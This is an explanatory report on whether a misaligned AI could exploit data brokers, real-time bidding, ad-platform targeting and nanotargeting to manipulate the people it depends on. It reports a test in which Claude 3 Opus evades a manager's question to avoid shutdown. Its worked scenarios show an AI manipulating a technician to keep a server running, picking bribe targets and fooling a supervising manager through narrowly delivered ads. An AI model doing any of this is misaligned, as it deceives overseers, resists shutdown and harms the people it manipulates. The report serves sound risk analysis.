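# Could a misaligned AI use data brokers, advertising platforms and recommender systems to manipulate people?

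## The argument and its four premises

Companies in rich countries hold detailed records about most adults, and several industries make money by using such records to influence people. Data brokers sell or license data about people with whom they have no direct relationship. Advertising platforms let a business describe the people it wants to reach, and the platforms then find those people. Recommender systems choose and order what each user sees on a video site or a social feed, based on predictions of how that user will respond. Companies developed these tools to sell products and hold attention, but some people who think about AI risk worry that an AI system with its own aims could use them to manipulate the people whose help it needs.

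An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Misuse is a separate problem, in which a person uses an obedient system to cause harm, as when a scammer clones the voice of a victim's relative to get a money transfer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of general-purpose AI and its risks, mainly discusses misuse when it covers manipulation, but it adds that manipulative content could help AI systems evade oversight if developers lost control of them.

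### Why influence would be useful

A misaligned AI in conditions like today's would depend on people. Somebody else would own and pay for the computers it runs on, and an engineer could retrain it or switch it off. It could write emails, but a person would have to sign a lease, install a server or let a courier in. Theft and honest work might get it some of what it lacks. Persuasion could get it more, which is why *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks drawn from earlier literature, includes the possibility that a misaligned system persuades people to give it resources or weapons. In the talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Anna Gausen calls influence over people a critical juncture in other risks, including loss of control.

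In one experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers told Anthropic's model Claude 3 Opus to defend its goal at all costs, then showed it messages suggesting that its operators were about to replace it. When a manager in the scenario asked how a copy of the model had reached another server, the model reasoned that a frank answer might lead to another way of shutting it down, and gave a vague one. The researchers had supplied the goal, so this is poor evidence about whether models acquire such goals unprompted. But it illustrates that a model trying to avoid being shut down may need to influence only one person rather than the public.

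This dependence on people may not last. An AI that could run its own factories and power stations would need people's goodwill much less. So the argument applies mainly to a middle period, when an AI can pursue its own aims over weeks or months but still needs people to carry them out.

### What counts as manipulation

In this report, manipulation means influencing someone by exploiting weaknesses in their judgement or by hiding the influence's purpose, as opposed to giving them reasons. Suppose an AI wants a data-centre technician to leave a server running over the weekend. It could explain, truthfully, that stopping the job will destroy a week of work, which is honest persuasion. It could threaten to publish the technician's private photographs, which is coercion. It could forge an instruction from the technician's manager, which is the method of fraud, where a false statement gets the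 victim to hand something over. Or it could discover that the technician dreads blame, wait until the end of a long shift, and mention that the last person to stop a job early received a reprimand. This is manipulation even if the story is true, because it exploits the technician's fear and tiredness.

This follows Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's *Online Manipulation* (2019) fairly closely. They describe manipulation as hidden influence that exploits cognitive or emotional weaknesses to steer a decision towards the manipulator's ends. They say persuasion appeals openly to a person's power to decide, while coercion removes the acceptable alternatives. They also hold that a manipulator doesn't have to plant a false belief, though many do.

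The definition includes an "or" because hiddenness alone would leave out too many cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in 2026, gives the examples of nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure, which the victim can usually see and which most people would still call manipulative. Philosophers have tried defining manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery and as pressure, but each account has trouble with cases that suit another. Joel Rudinow's 1978 definition covered both deception and playing on a person's supposed weakness. Nobody has explained what the two halves of any such definition have in common, but that gap is tolerable here because knowledge of a particular person would help with either half. The boundary remains contested, and researchers who measure manipulation by AI systems do not all draw it in the same place.

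### A true advertisement at a bad moment

The definition is hardest to apply to an advertisement that contains nothing false. For example, a financial adviser advertises a service for investing lump sums and states the fees correctly. The advertisement reaches a woman nine days after her husband's death, before a life-insurance payment arrives.

There is a reasonable case that nothing is wrong here. She may well need an adviser. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that accurate information seems less likely to manipulate than other kinds of advertising, and every advertisement has to arrive at some time. But the entry also answers arguments from inevitability. Passengers on a crowded train can't avoid bumping into each other, but that doesn't make it acceptable to bump a rival out of the door on purpose. The entry also allows that even accurate information might manipulate through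 the selection of what to present, and choosing when to present it seems closely similar.

The same advertisement can be persuasion or manipulation, depending on why the adviser picked that week. It is persuasion if the adviser picked it because decisions about the payment are due then. The timing fits her need, and the adviser could print the reason on the advertisement without losing the sale. It is manipulation if the adviser picked that week because newly bereaved people compare fewer offers, since the timing then exploits a weakness in her judgement and the sale probably depends on her not knowing the reason.

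Software complicates this because there may be no motive to find. A program can try thousands of moments and keep the ones that lead to sales, without anyone learning that people bought because they were grieving. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) treats intent as one of the concepts that any definition depends on, alongside incentives, covertness and harm, and concludes that nobody can yet rule out systems learning to manipulate without their designers intending it. The philosopher Michael Klenk offers the most useful answer here. In the encyclopedia's summary of his view, a manipulator disregards whether the method of influence gives the target any reason to act. An AI that keeps whatever works, regardless of how it works, fits that description, and we need no further theory of machine minds to apply it.

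Two examples from Facebook make the case more plausible. In 2017, as Susser and colleagues recount, an Australian newspaper reported on a leaked Facebook document that described how the company could work out when teenagers felt "stressed", "useless" or "a failure". Facebook called the report misleading and denied that the work was meant for targeting advertisements. The same year, the company's marketing blog published findings about how people in five countries behaved online around a break-up, including a gap between the break-up and the post that announced it. Raicu's *Targeting a Broken Heart* presents this as an ethics case study. The legal scholar Ryan Calo, quoted in Stanford CIS's *Is This the Grossest Advertising Strategy of All Time?*, says that to catch people at their most vulnerable, an advertiser must be able to reach them at practically any time.

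### Four ways to use a profile

A profile is a set of recorded and inferred facts tied to one person, household or device. An AI could try to get the benefit of a profile in four ways.

A misaligned AI could build a profile of a person itself, from public posts, leaked files or its own conversations with them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* prints an example from a study of phishing, in which an email by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, based on an AI-written profile, flatters a researcher about a recent paper and invites them to click through to a collaboration. The AI could also buy the profile from a broker and use its copy through any channel, including a phone call. It could use a profile it never sees by telling an advertising platform what sort of person to reach and letting the platform do the matching, but it could then act only through advertisements that the platform agrees to show.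 Or it could seize the system that holds the profiles, by breaking in or by gaining control of an account with the right permissions. Seizing a recommender system would give it both data about the users and a way to reach them.

These routes face different obstacles. A broker may want to know who the customer is, a platform may reject the advertisement, and a security team may notice the intrusion. An AI can build a profile itself without anyone's consent, so that route is also the baseline for judging the other three. If an AI can learn enough about someone from an hour of conversation, buying a file on them adds little.

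### The premises

The argument that commercial data systems would help a misaligned AI manipulate people has four premises. The second concerns AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to take a series of actions, such as placing orders or editing accounts.

1. Commercial systems hold information that predicts what moves particular people.
2. An AI agent could obtain that information, or use it without seeing it.
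3. Using it would move people more than the AI could move them without it.
4. The extra influence would change the AI's prospects.

Any one of these premises can fail while the others hold. Brokers might hold plenty of data that predicts who will switch banks but not what would persuade a bank employee to approve an odd transfer. The data might be as revealing as its sellers claim, but identity checks might keep an AI from getting it. Even if the data is revealing and the AI can get it, it might be redundant. The third premise is about uplift, the difference a tool makes compared with what the AI could do without it. A profile would have to make an AI more persuasive than it already is, and AI systems are already quite persuasive. In one study in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people's beliefs about the answers to trivia questions moved by 17 percentage points after they talked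 with AI systems, compared with 9 points after they talked with other people.

The last claim is the easiest to overlook. Extra influence helps the AI only if it reaches people who control something the AI needs, and reaches them in time. For example, an AI could become measurably better at influencing a million shoppers without being any better able to stop the dozen engineers who are about to retrain it.

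All four premises also have to be true for the same people on the same occasion. Someone who gives each premise an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all four together about a 41 per cent chance. Good evidence for one premise, such as proof that brokers sell alarming data, can therefore leave the conclusion in doubt.

### Early statements of the worry

The best-known early version of the argument is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 8*, Bostrom names six "superpowers" that would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world. One is social manipulation, which would help it escape human control and win support; others include hacking and making money. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined.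 A system that good at manipulating people would hardly need a data broker, so the case for commercial profiles is more relevant to weaker systems, which might get from industry what they could not work out alone. The guide also includes an objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis that challenges the fourth premise. He doubted that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. An elephant, for example, has a far bigger brain than a mouse but does not rule over mice.

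*Persuasion Tools* (Kokotajlo, 2020) gave commercial targeting a more central place in the argument. Kokotajlo counted the data analysis done by advertisers and political campaigns, and the algorithms behind news feeds, as persuasion tools already in use. He imagined later tools that had learned from millions of conversations which sequence of remarks shifts the views of a given kind of person. He was thinking mainly of human users, namely ideological groups and governments that would use such tools on their own followers as well as on outsiders. He expected the tools to improve slowly and defences to improve alongside them, and he gave only a 5 per cent chance that the problem was more important than AI alignment.

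Beth Barnes's *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021) is more sceptical about existing tools. Barnes thought the effects of persuasion through social media were probably exaggerated, since people whom strangers could easily persuade would have done badly in the ancestral environment. On this view, the limit on persuasion is the time a persuader spends with someone. Friends and spouses change minds because they are around for years, and an AI companion might do the same. Barnes granted that knowing in detail why someone holds a belief allows better-targeted persuasion, which is an early form of the third premise. Overall, Barnes estimated that persuasion, as a problem distinct from alignment, posed perhaps a tenth of the threat of more standard alignment failures.

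Barnes wrote before ChatGPT. Hundreds of millions of people now encounter AI-generated content every day, so personal time is much less scarce than it was. This strengthens the general worry about AI persuasion but may weaken the specific worry about data brokers, because people freely tell their assistants a great deal about themselves. A later forum post, *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, rejects the idea of the AI as a salesman. It argues that people will have every incentive to believe a useful system, and that the difficulty will be noticing when something the system tells them is off.

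The debate closest to this argument took place on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk. One contributor complained that AI safety researchers left privacy to others because they saw it as an ethical issue with no bearing on catastrophe. The contributor argued that more data about a person allows a better simulation of that person, and that a very capable AI could gather the data by setting up shell companies to deal with data providers, or by hacking them. The proposed remedy was to use encryption and local storage to keep data out of central databases.

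Most of the replies addressed the third premise. One commenter, who had spent several years working on machine learning for advertising, had concluded that most people fall into groups. A manipulator could match a person to a group and use whatever works on that group, so secrecy protects a person only if everyone similar is equally secretive. Another commenter argued that learning from data has diminishing returns, and guessed that a thirty-year-old who had always used unencrypted messages had already given away more than 90 per cent of what mattered. Someone else answered that data becomes outdated as people change their minds. The original contributor also withdrew a claim that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy notorious for its use of Facebook data, had shifted people's preferences on a large scale. Of these points, the one about groups most weakens the case for privacy as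 a personal defence, but it does less to weaken the worry about brokers, because they also sell labels that put people in groups.

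## What data brokers collect and infer about a person

A data broker sells data about people with whom it has no direct relationship. For example, a company that buys a supermarket's customer records, merges them with files from elsewhere and sells the result is a broker. The supermarket is not a broker when it studies its own shoppers, because they know the company and chose to deal with it. Rijo (2026) makes this distinction in *Explaining data broker*, a guide for people who work in advertising. Sherman (2021), in *Data Brokers and Sensitive Data on US Individuals*, found no agreed definition in US law and pointed out that the definitions in Vermont and California leave out many companies that buy and sell personal data.

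The fullest official account of the trade is still *Data Brokers* (2014), a report by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. In December 2012 the FTC ordered nine brokers of different sizes to explain where they got their data, what products they made from it and who bought them. Five sold marketing products, four sold tools for checking identities or detecting fraud, and three ran people-search websites, with some doing more than one of these.

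People-search sites let anyone look up a person's public records by name. The FTC noted that people use these sites to find old friends or look into a possible date, and that stalkers can use them too. Large marketing brokers are less open. Acxiom, one of the biggest, does not supply data to individual consumers and requires companies to sign a contract to get its products.

Credit bureaus also sell files on people who never chose to deal with them, but their main product is more strictly regulated. Since 1970 the Fair Credit Reporting Act has governed files that companies use to make decisions about credit, jobs, insurance and housing. Bureaus must take reasonable steps to keep those files accurate, and people can see and correct them. A 2013 Senate Commerce Committee staff report observed that the Act generally does not cover marketing data, which has far less legal protection. Companies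 therefore have a weaker legal duty to keep files accurate when the files are used to influence people. Experian sells both kinds of data. It is a credit bureau, but it also sells Mosaic, a product that sorts consumers into marketing groups and was discussed at the hearing covered in AdExchanger's *Sen. Jay Rockefeller Puts Acxiom, Epsilon and Experian on Notice*.

Unlike a broker, a platform such as Meta can track what its users do on their accounts, but it also receives data about them from other companies. Consumer Reports, a US consumer organisation, and the news outlet The Markup examined the Facebook data of 709 volunteers. On average, 2,230 companies had sent Facebook information about each volunteer, according to The Daily Upside's *For Sale*.

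### How a purchase becomes a label

Suppose a man in Ohio buys a tent using his loyalty card. The shop records the item, price, date and payment method, and sells the record. The county's property register gives the size of his house and whether it has a pool, and the state's licence records show that he fishes. He fills in a warranty card for the tent with his name, postal address and email address. An advertising company pays the maker of a weather app on his phone to include code that reports where the phone has been. Rijo lists most of these kinds of source, along with court filings, surveys and other brokers, and the FTC's study includes fishing licences.

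A large broker would get most of this information second-hand. None of the nine companies in the FTC's study collected data directly from consumers, and most of their commercial data came from other brokers. Some suppliers hired people to visit local government offices and compile the records there. Seven of the nine companies bought from or sold to each other. The man would therefore find it almost impossible to trace the record of his tent purchase from the shop to the company that used it. Trading data also makes mistakes harder to catch. Brokers test new data partly by comparing it with other sources, but several of the nine shared suppliers, so one supplier's error could appear in two brokers' data and seem to be confirmed.

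By now the broker has records of a purchase under a loyalty-card number, a house under a name and address, and a trail of locations under an advertising ID, a code that lets advertisers recognise a phone. It also has a warranty card with his postal and email addresses. Identity resolution means working out which records belong to the same person. The warranty card connects the house to his email address. If he joined the loyalty scheme with the same email address, the purchase connects too. If he logs in to a shopping app with that email address, the app can connect it to his phone.

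Companies often do this matching with hashed email addresses. Hashing is a calculation that turns an address into a string of characters. The same address always produces the same string, so two companies can find the customers they share without showing each other their lists. Anyone who already has the man's email address can calculate the string too, so hashing doesn't make him anonymous.

Brokers can also match him to his television, home internet connection and car, because they can hold identifiers for all three, according to The Markup's *Data brokers have detailed files on you. Here’s what’s in them* (2026). Any of these links can be wrong. A father and son may share a name and address, and everyone in a house shares an internet connection, so a teenager's browsing can end up in a parent's file.

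The broker then infers things about the person that nobody recorded. It makes some of these inferences with simple rules. In the FTC's examples, a broker infers that a person with a boating licence is interested in boating, and that a person who has bought two Fords is loyal to Ford. Brokers can also use rules to define a segment, which is a labelled group of people that they sell for targeting. A segment called "Soccer Moms" might include every woman between 21 and 45 who has children and has bought sporting goods in the past two years.

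Other inferences come from statistical models. To predict who will buy camping gear, a broker works out what last year's buyers have in common and searches its database for other people with the same characteristics. Someone who has never camped may be labelled a likely buyer because he owns a similar house and subscribes to similar magazines. The FTC described brokers using this method to predict who would dispute a credit-card charge and who would respond to advertisements for medicines. Brokers typically can't see people's bank accounts, so they estimate income in much the same way, using a person's address, past purchases and the finances of similar consumers.

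Brokers sell the results in several forms. A list gives the buyer names and contact details, which a camping catalogue could use for a mailing. A buyer that already has a list can pay the broker to add facts to it. Rapleaf, one of the nine companies in the FTC's study, could take a set of email addresses and add each owner's age, gender, marital status and thirty other details. A lookup lets the buyer find out something about one person, such as whether the John Smith applying for a loan really lives at 123 Main Street. A segment lets the buyer advertise to everyone with a certain label, usually without learning who they are.

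An AI that bought a list or a lookup could use the facts when emailing or phoning someone, whereas one that bought a segment could only show advertisements to the people in it. A buyer may also use a segment for a purpose its label doesn't suggest. The FTC pointed out that a motorcycle dealer could use a segment called "Biker Enthusiasts" to send coupons, while an insurer could take the same label as a sign of risky behaviour.

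### The Acxiom files

The FTC relied mostly on what brokers told it about themselves. More recently, several states have passed laws letting residents request the data a company holds on them, and Consumer Reports encouraged people to use these laws and share what they received. Consumer Reports had collected more than 100 files when The Markup's *Who's buying your personal data* (2026) reported on the project in September. Acxiom stood out for its size and its detailed answers. Other brokers were less forthcoming, and a third of data brokers failed to fulfil the requests, according to Consumer Reports' *Companies Make It Hard to Access Your Personal Data*. The project therefore reveals more about the brokers that complied than about those that didn't.

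In the files the reporters reviewed, Acxiom had made predictions in more than 3,000 categories. Many were scores from 0 to 100 for how likely the person was to do something, such as spend money at Nike or Buffalo Wild Wings, own a particular model of car, respond to an offer to consolidate a student loan, or give to charity. Acxiom also estimated more intimate things, such as people's alcohol use and body mass index, the chance that they were short of food, and whether they would get a mammogram or could pay their medical bills. Brokers make guesses like these about health without seeing medical records.

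Tracey Reed, who works for a nonprofit organisation in Oregon, received a 58-page file containing a supposed history of her income, jobs, education, online shopping and charitable giving, and of where she had lived, down to the latitude and longitude. She said much of it was wrong. Other volunteers also found errors, and one report contained six different guesses at a person's age. A broker may keep conflicting guesses because they come from different suppliers or models, and a buyer would have to decide which to believe.

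The privacy experts The Markup interviewed thought the list of buyers was the most revealing part. Laws in Oregon, Minnesota and other states require companies to name the businesses they sell a person's data to, and the Acxiom files listed more than 100. They included the insurers GEICO and State Farm, the banks Citi, JPMorgan Chase and US Bank, the drug company Janssen, and General Motors. Consumer Reports acknowledged that it uses information from brokers itself, including Acxiom, to identify likely members.

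General Motors also sold its customers' driving data to brokers without their explicit consent, according to *Regulating Data Brokers in the Age of AI* (2026), a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI. The brokers used the data to build risk scores for car insurers. The sales came to light in 2024, after many owners saw their premiums rise or lost their cover.

### What has changed since 2014

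Data brokers are older than the internet. Acxiom began in 1969 by compiling mailing lists for the Democratic Party and moved into commercial mail in 1975. By the time of the FTC's study, Acxiom had information on about 700 million people worldwide, with over 3,000 segments for nearly every consumer in the United States. Another of the nine brokers in the study was adding three billion records to its databases every month.

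Acxiom now claims to have data on billions of people, including roughly 95 per cent of American adults. It had little room to grow in the United States, because it could already label almost everyone there twelve years ago. The number of things it predicts about each American may not have changed much either. The FTC counted over 3,000 segments in 2014, and The Markup counted over 3,000 categories of prediction in the recent files, although segments and categories may not be equivalent.

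In 2014 brokers found people online mainly through cookies, which are small files that websites leave in a browser, and through sites where people registered. They were only starting to do the same on mobile phones. Now they can also connect a person to a television and a car. Stanford HAI reports that some brokers offer more than 10,000 types of data. The Markup's *From “Heavy Purchasers” of Pregnancy Tests to the Depression-Prone* (2023) analysed 650,000 segments from Xandr, an advertising platform that Microsoft owned, and found that the market as a whole has far more labels than any single broker. Many of the segments must overlap, because different companies sell their own versions of the same group.

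More than 575 brokers had registered with California by February 2026. Nobody kept such a register in 2014, so the figure reflects the state's registration law more than growth in the industry. According to Stanford HAI, 32 registered brokers sell data to a new kind of customer, developers of generative AI, though little is known about how the developers use it. Some large companies have left the business. Oracle, for example, bought Datalogix, another of the nine brokers in the FTC's study, and closed its whole advertising division in 2024.

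### Six entries in a technician's file

When the FTC (2014) announced its study, chairwoman Edith Ramirez said that data brokers often know as much about people as their family and friends do, or more. She mentioned purchases, income, and political and religious affiliations. She may well have been right about those subjects, but someone who wants to influence a person also needs to know other things.

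In the earlier example, an AI wants a data-centre technician to leave a server running over the weekend. The entries below are invented, but The Markup found entries of each kind in brokers' files.

| Entry in the file | What it might tell a manipulator | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Home coordinates and job history | Where he lives, and perhaps that he works at the data centre | Whether he still works there, his shifts, and which machines he can touch |
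| Two children, aged 6 and 9 | A believable subject for a message, and a reason he may want to leave on time | Whether they live with him, and how he weighs them against his job |
| Student-loan offer: 84 out of 100 | He may have debts and may read a message about them | How much he owes, and whether he would break a rule for money |
| Charitable giving: 71 out of 100 | He may respond to a request for a donation | Which causes he cares about, and whether he is as generous with favours at work |
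| Alcohol use: high | His spending may resemble that of people who drink a lot | Whether he drinks at all, and whether he would mind people knowing |
| Past victim of fraud: yes | Someone has deceived him before | Whether this has made him an easier target or a more suspicious one |

In the earlier example, the manipulator succeeded by discovering that the technician dreads blame. None of these entries reveals that, though a colleague might notice it within a month. The most useful entries are probably the plainest ones, such as a former employer, because a stranger who mentions the right one seems more familiar. But if the job history is as unreliable as Reed said her file was, the stranger could name the wrong employer and raise suspicion.

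Another limitation of the scores is that they predict what someone will do, while the first premise of the argument needs information about what would change their mind. A man who had already decided to consolidate his student loans would have a high score and would respond to a letter about them, but he might have consolidated them without it. The predictions are also weak for any one person. Suppose that 2 in every 100 people respond to the letter, and that 6 in every 100 people with high scores do. A lender that sends 100,000 letters to high scorers gets 6,000 responses instead of the 2,000 it would get from people chosen at random, so the score is well worth buying. But 94 out of 100 high scorers still ignore the letter, and the technician is probably one of them.

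These weak scores become more useful if the AI has a choice of people. Suppose any one of 200 technicians could give the AI what it needs, and the same percentages applied to accepting a bribe. The chance that at least one would accept is about 33 per cent if the AI approached 20 of them at random, and about 71 per cent if it approached the 20 with the highest scores. This calculation favours the AI, because it assumes that a score for answering loan offers also predicts who takes bribes, and that nobody who refuses reports the attempt.

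## How advertising systems aim a message at particular people

A broker's label can affect what a person sees only when some system connects it to that person's screen. On much of the web and in many phone apps, that system is real-time bidding, an automated auction for each ad space in which the seller sends data about the viewer to many possible buyers. Facebook and LinkedIn instead use their own profiles of their users to match ads to people.

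### An auction while the page loads

Suppose the man in Ohio who bought the tent opens the weather app on his phone. The app has a space for an advertisement, so its code contacts an ad exchange, a company that runs auctions for ad space. The exchange sends several bidders a bid request, a message describing the space and the man. Most bidders are demand-side platforms, companies that buy space for many advertisers. Almost all exchanges write the message in the same format, OpenRTB, which the industry body IAB Tech Lab maintains.

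*Explaining bid request* (Rijo, 2026) describes the message block by block. One block names the app, or gives the page address if the space is on a website. Another describes the phone, including its model, IP address and advertising ID. It can also give latitude and longitude, and record whether they came from GPS or a cruder estimate. A block about the user holds the exchange's ID for the man, and also the bidder's ID for him if the exchange and bidder have already matched their records.

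The user block can also hold a list of segments, called user.data. Each entry names a data provider and gives the codes of the segments that provider has put the person in, as an example in The MediaGrid's *General Format Guidelines* shows. One request can combine entries from several providers, including third parties, according to the programmers' documentation on docs.rs. The man's request might carry a code from the app's owner for an interest in the outdoors and another from a broker for likely buyers of camping gear.

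Some of the available codes are more sensitive. *In re Google's RTB Practices* (2025), a complaint to the FTC by the campaign groups EPIC and ICCL Enforce, notes that Google's system accepts codes from a standard list of more than 1,999 categories, including one for payday and emergency loans. The complaint says another code denotes a person who works in aerospace and defence procurement, but its own footnote gives the label as "purchase intent" in that industry. That is a guess about what someone may buy and a much weaker clue to where they work. The list shows only what a request may contain, and many requests will contain less.

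A bidder that recognises the man's ID can look him up in its own records or in segments it has bought, even if the request doesn't describe him. It then checks whether any of its customers want to reach him. A camping shop may have asked for likely tent buyers in Ohio and set a maximum price. The bidder typically has 100 to 150 milliseconds to reply with a price or decline. The exchange picks a winner and notifies it, and the advertisement appears above the forecast.

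The camping shop chooses segments and a budget but doesn't take part in the auction directly, because the demand-side platform receives the bid requests. An AI placing orders as an ordinary customer would be in the same position. Software agents can already book some segments. *Advertisers gain 900 BCN audience segments bookable by AI prompt* (Rijo, 2026) describes a service that allows this, which draws on more than 80 million profiles from over 50 German web domains.

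### What the losing bidders receive

Bidders can't price a space without knowing who will see it, so the exchange has to send them the description before the auction is decided. Rijo (2026) points out in *Explaining bidstream* that nothing in the process takes the data back from the losing bidders. A company could lose almost every auction and still build up a record of where a phone goes and what its owner reads. EPIC and ICCL Enforce allege that bidders add this data to the dossiers they already hold.

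The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL, 2022), the parent body of ICCL Enforce, estimated that the industry broadcast people's online activity and location 178 trillion times a year in the United States and Europe, and 747 times a day for the average American. It also found that Google allowed 4,698 companies to receive such data about people in the United States. Rijo reports that the 2025 complaint put Google's own broadcasts about Americans at about 31 billion a day, or roughly 90 per person.

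Industry figures are higher still. The exchange PubMatic alone handles about 2.7 trillion bid requests a day, more than five times the daily total that ICCL's estimate implies for all exchanges in the United States and Europe. But many requests are copies. The average publisher using these auctions worked with 24.5 selling platforms in March 2025, and several of them may offer the same space at once. The number of requests is therefore a poor measure of how much anyone learns about a person. Only about two requests in a thousand lead to an advertisement, so the number is more useful for showing how rarely a recipient wins.

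Google's rules forbid a losing buyer from using the data to build profiles or combining it with data from elsewhere, and they cap storage at 18 months. Such rules are hard to enforce because an exchange can't see what a bidder does with its own database. In 2019 the UK's data protection regulator concluded that relying on contracts to control how the data is passed on did not seem appropriate. *Reassessing where real-time bidding fits into the risk landscape*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes a campaign that used data from these auctions to force a priest out of his post.

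To get this data, an AI would have to become a bidder or buy it from one. Any company that meets an exchange's requirements can bid, but it needs servers that reply in about a tenth of a second, so bidding is much harder to set up than an advertising account.

### Using a profile without seeing it

Facebook can sell targeted advertisements without showing advertisers its profiles of users. *Unique on Facebook* (González-Cabañas, Cuevas and colleagues, 2021) describes how this worked at the time. Facebook inferred each user's interests from what they did on Facebook and on other sites where the company had a presence. An advertiser chose a location and could add interests, ages and other attributes. Facebook then showed the advertisement to users who matched. The advertiser could see how many people the advertisement had reached and how many clicks it had received, but not the users' names.

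To create a custom audience, an advertiser uploads a list of people's email addresses or phone numbers, and the platform finds the matching accounts. A shop might use this to reach past customers. In 2021 Facebook required at least 100 people on the list and made the advertiser responsible for getting their consent. An AI with a stolen staff directory could upload that instead, if it lied about consent and the platform didn't check.

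A lookalike audience extends a list to people who aren't on it. The advertiser might supply a list of a thousand people who answered an earlier advertisement, and the platform looks for other users who resemble them. The advertiser doesn't need to know what the people on the list have in common, which could be their age, an unusual mix of hobbies, or a habit of scrolling at three in the morning.

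The platform also chooses who within the audience sees the advertisement, because a budget rarely covers everyone. The advertiser names a goal, such as getting people to sign up, and the platform predicts how likely each person is to do it. If an advertiser will pay £10 for a sign-up, showing the advertisement to someone with a 1 in 100 chance of signing up is worth 10 pence, and showing it to someone with a 1 in 1,000 chance is worth a penny. In a simple auction, the advertiser can therefore outbid more rivals for the first person. Each response gives the platform more data for later predictions.

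This process can narrow an audience that the advertiser left wide. *Discrimination through optimization* (2019) tested delivery on Facebook and found that an advertisement's budget and content each affected which groups saw it, even when the targeting was very broad. The financial adviser in the earlier example might reach newly bereaved people this way without choosing them, because those people signed up more often than others.

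| Method | What the advertiser supplies | What the platform works out | What the advertiser need not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interests and attributes | A description, such as nurses in Leeds who like running | Which users fit it | Who they are |
| Custom audience | Email addresses or phone numbers | Which accounts they belong to | What those people do online |
| Lookalike audience | A list of people who responded before | Which other users resemble them | What the two groups have in common |
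| Automated delivery | An advertisement and a goal | Who is likely to act on it | Which kinds of people respond, or why |

An AI could therefore still use Facebook's profiles to target advertisements even if a law stopped Facebook from handing them over. It couldn't phone the people it reached, though, because it wouldn't know who they were.

Some information does get back to the advertiser. If an advertisement goes only to people in one segment, anyone who clicks on it and leaves an email address probably reveals that they are in that segment. González-Cabañas and colleagues recount that in 2010 researchers worked out a friend's age from the way Facebook delivered advertisements to her.

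### Learning what works

Platforms also let advertisers test one message against another. The advertiser writes two versions, the platform shows each to a random part of the audience, and the advertiser sees which gets more responses. An AI could do this with dozens of versions and keep the best, without needing to know why people preferred it.

The results of comparing two versions of an advertisement are easy to misread, because the platform may deliver them to different kinds of people. Suppose an AI wants to recruit people for odd jobs in data centres. One version of its advertisement promises quick money and the other promises a part in something important. People with debts respond to either version 4 per cent of the time, and everyone else 1 per cent of the time, so the wording makes no difference. But the platform predicts that people with debts will like the money version, so it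 makes them 80 per cent of that version's viewers and only 20 per cent of the other's. The money version then gets a response rate of 3.4 per cent and the other gets 1.6 per cent. The AI would wrongly conclude that the promise of money is about twice as persuasive.

This problem remains even when the audience is divided at random, because the platform then chooses whom to show the advertisement to within each half, and it can choose differently for each version. A difference in how the two groups of viewers respond may therefore reflect both the wording and who was shown each version. To separate these effects, the platform would have to deliver both versions in the same way, ignoring its predictions about who would like which.

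How much this matters depends on what the AI does next. If it keeps advertising on the same platform, it may not need to know whether the words or the delivery brought in the responses, because it will get both again. If it emails the winning message to a particular technician, it loses the platform's delivery, and it may have learned nothing about the words from the test.

A platform can also withhold an advertisement from a random group and compare that group with the people who were eligible to see it. This shows whether the campaign changed what people did, which click counts and broker scores can't. But it measures only the average effect across a group, and the effect on the technician may be very different.

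These tests also need many viewers. If 1 per cent of viewers respond to one version of a message and 1.5 per cent to another, an advertiser needs to show each version to nearly 8,000 people to detect the difference by the usual statistical standards. An AI trying to influence twelve engineers who are about to retrain it couldn't run such a test on them. It would have to test its messages on other people, and the engineers might react differently.

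### Reaching one person

Advertisers can target a message narrowly enough to reach a single person. In 2020, González-Cabañas and colleagues ran 21 campaigns on Facebook, each aimed at one of three members of their own team. For each campaign, they picked between 5 and 22 interests at random from the list Facebook had assigned to that person. They set the location to worldwide, so it excluded none of Facebook's 2.8 billion users. Nine campaigns reached only the intended person, including eight of the nine that used at least 18 interests.

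The nine successful campaigns cost 12 euro cents in total, and the first advertisement took between 44 minutes and about 32 hours of campaign time to reach the intended person. Some failed campaigns still came close enough to be useful. Two campaigns that used 12 interests to select their audience cost about €19 each and reached the intended person, along with 151 other people in one case and 200 in the other.

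The main weakness in this evidence is that the researchers already had the three people's interest lists. An outsider would have to guess around 18 interests correctly, which is hard because Facebook's software infers the interests, and its list may differ from what the person would say. The experiment also measured only whether the advertisements were delivered. The researchers told the three recipients to click, so their clicks don't show that an advertisement aimed at one person is persuasive.

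Targeting one person takes much less guesswork on LinkedIn, because users publish their skills. In *Analysis and Implementation of Nanotargeting on LinkedIn Based on Publicly Available Non-PII*, Merino, González-Cabañas and colleagues (2023) estimated that a person's location and 13 random skills from their profile had a 75 per cent chance of singling them out among about 970 million users. They tested this on three members of their own team, and every campaign that used 13 or more skills reached only the intended person. LinkedIn's guidelines set a minimum audience of 300, but its software did not enforce it.

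This result is more relevant to a misaligned AI than the Facebook one, because people list their jobs on LinkedIn and an AI could look there for engineers. The AI could also message them directly. Merino and colleagues argue that advertisements have some advantages over messages, because people are used to judging messages from strangers and some people disable them. About 10 per cent of the 120 prominent LinkedIn users they checked had disabled messages.

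Narrow targeting can also mislead someone about what other people are seeing. González-Cabañas and colleagues retell a story from the 2017 British election. The Labour leader, Jeremy Corbyn, wanted to spend heavily on digital advertisements encouraging people to register to vote. His campaign chiefs disagreed and spent £5,000 on Facebook advertisements that reached only Corbyn, his associates and a few sympathetic journalists, so he believed the campaign was running as he had asked. An AI that ran a company's advertising could try the same trick on the manager who supervised it.

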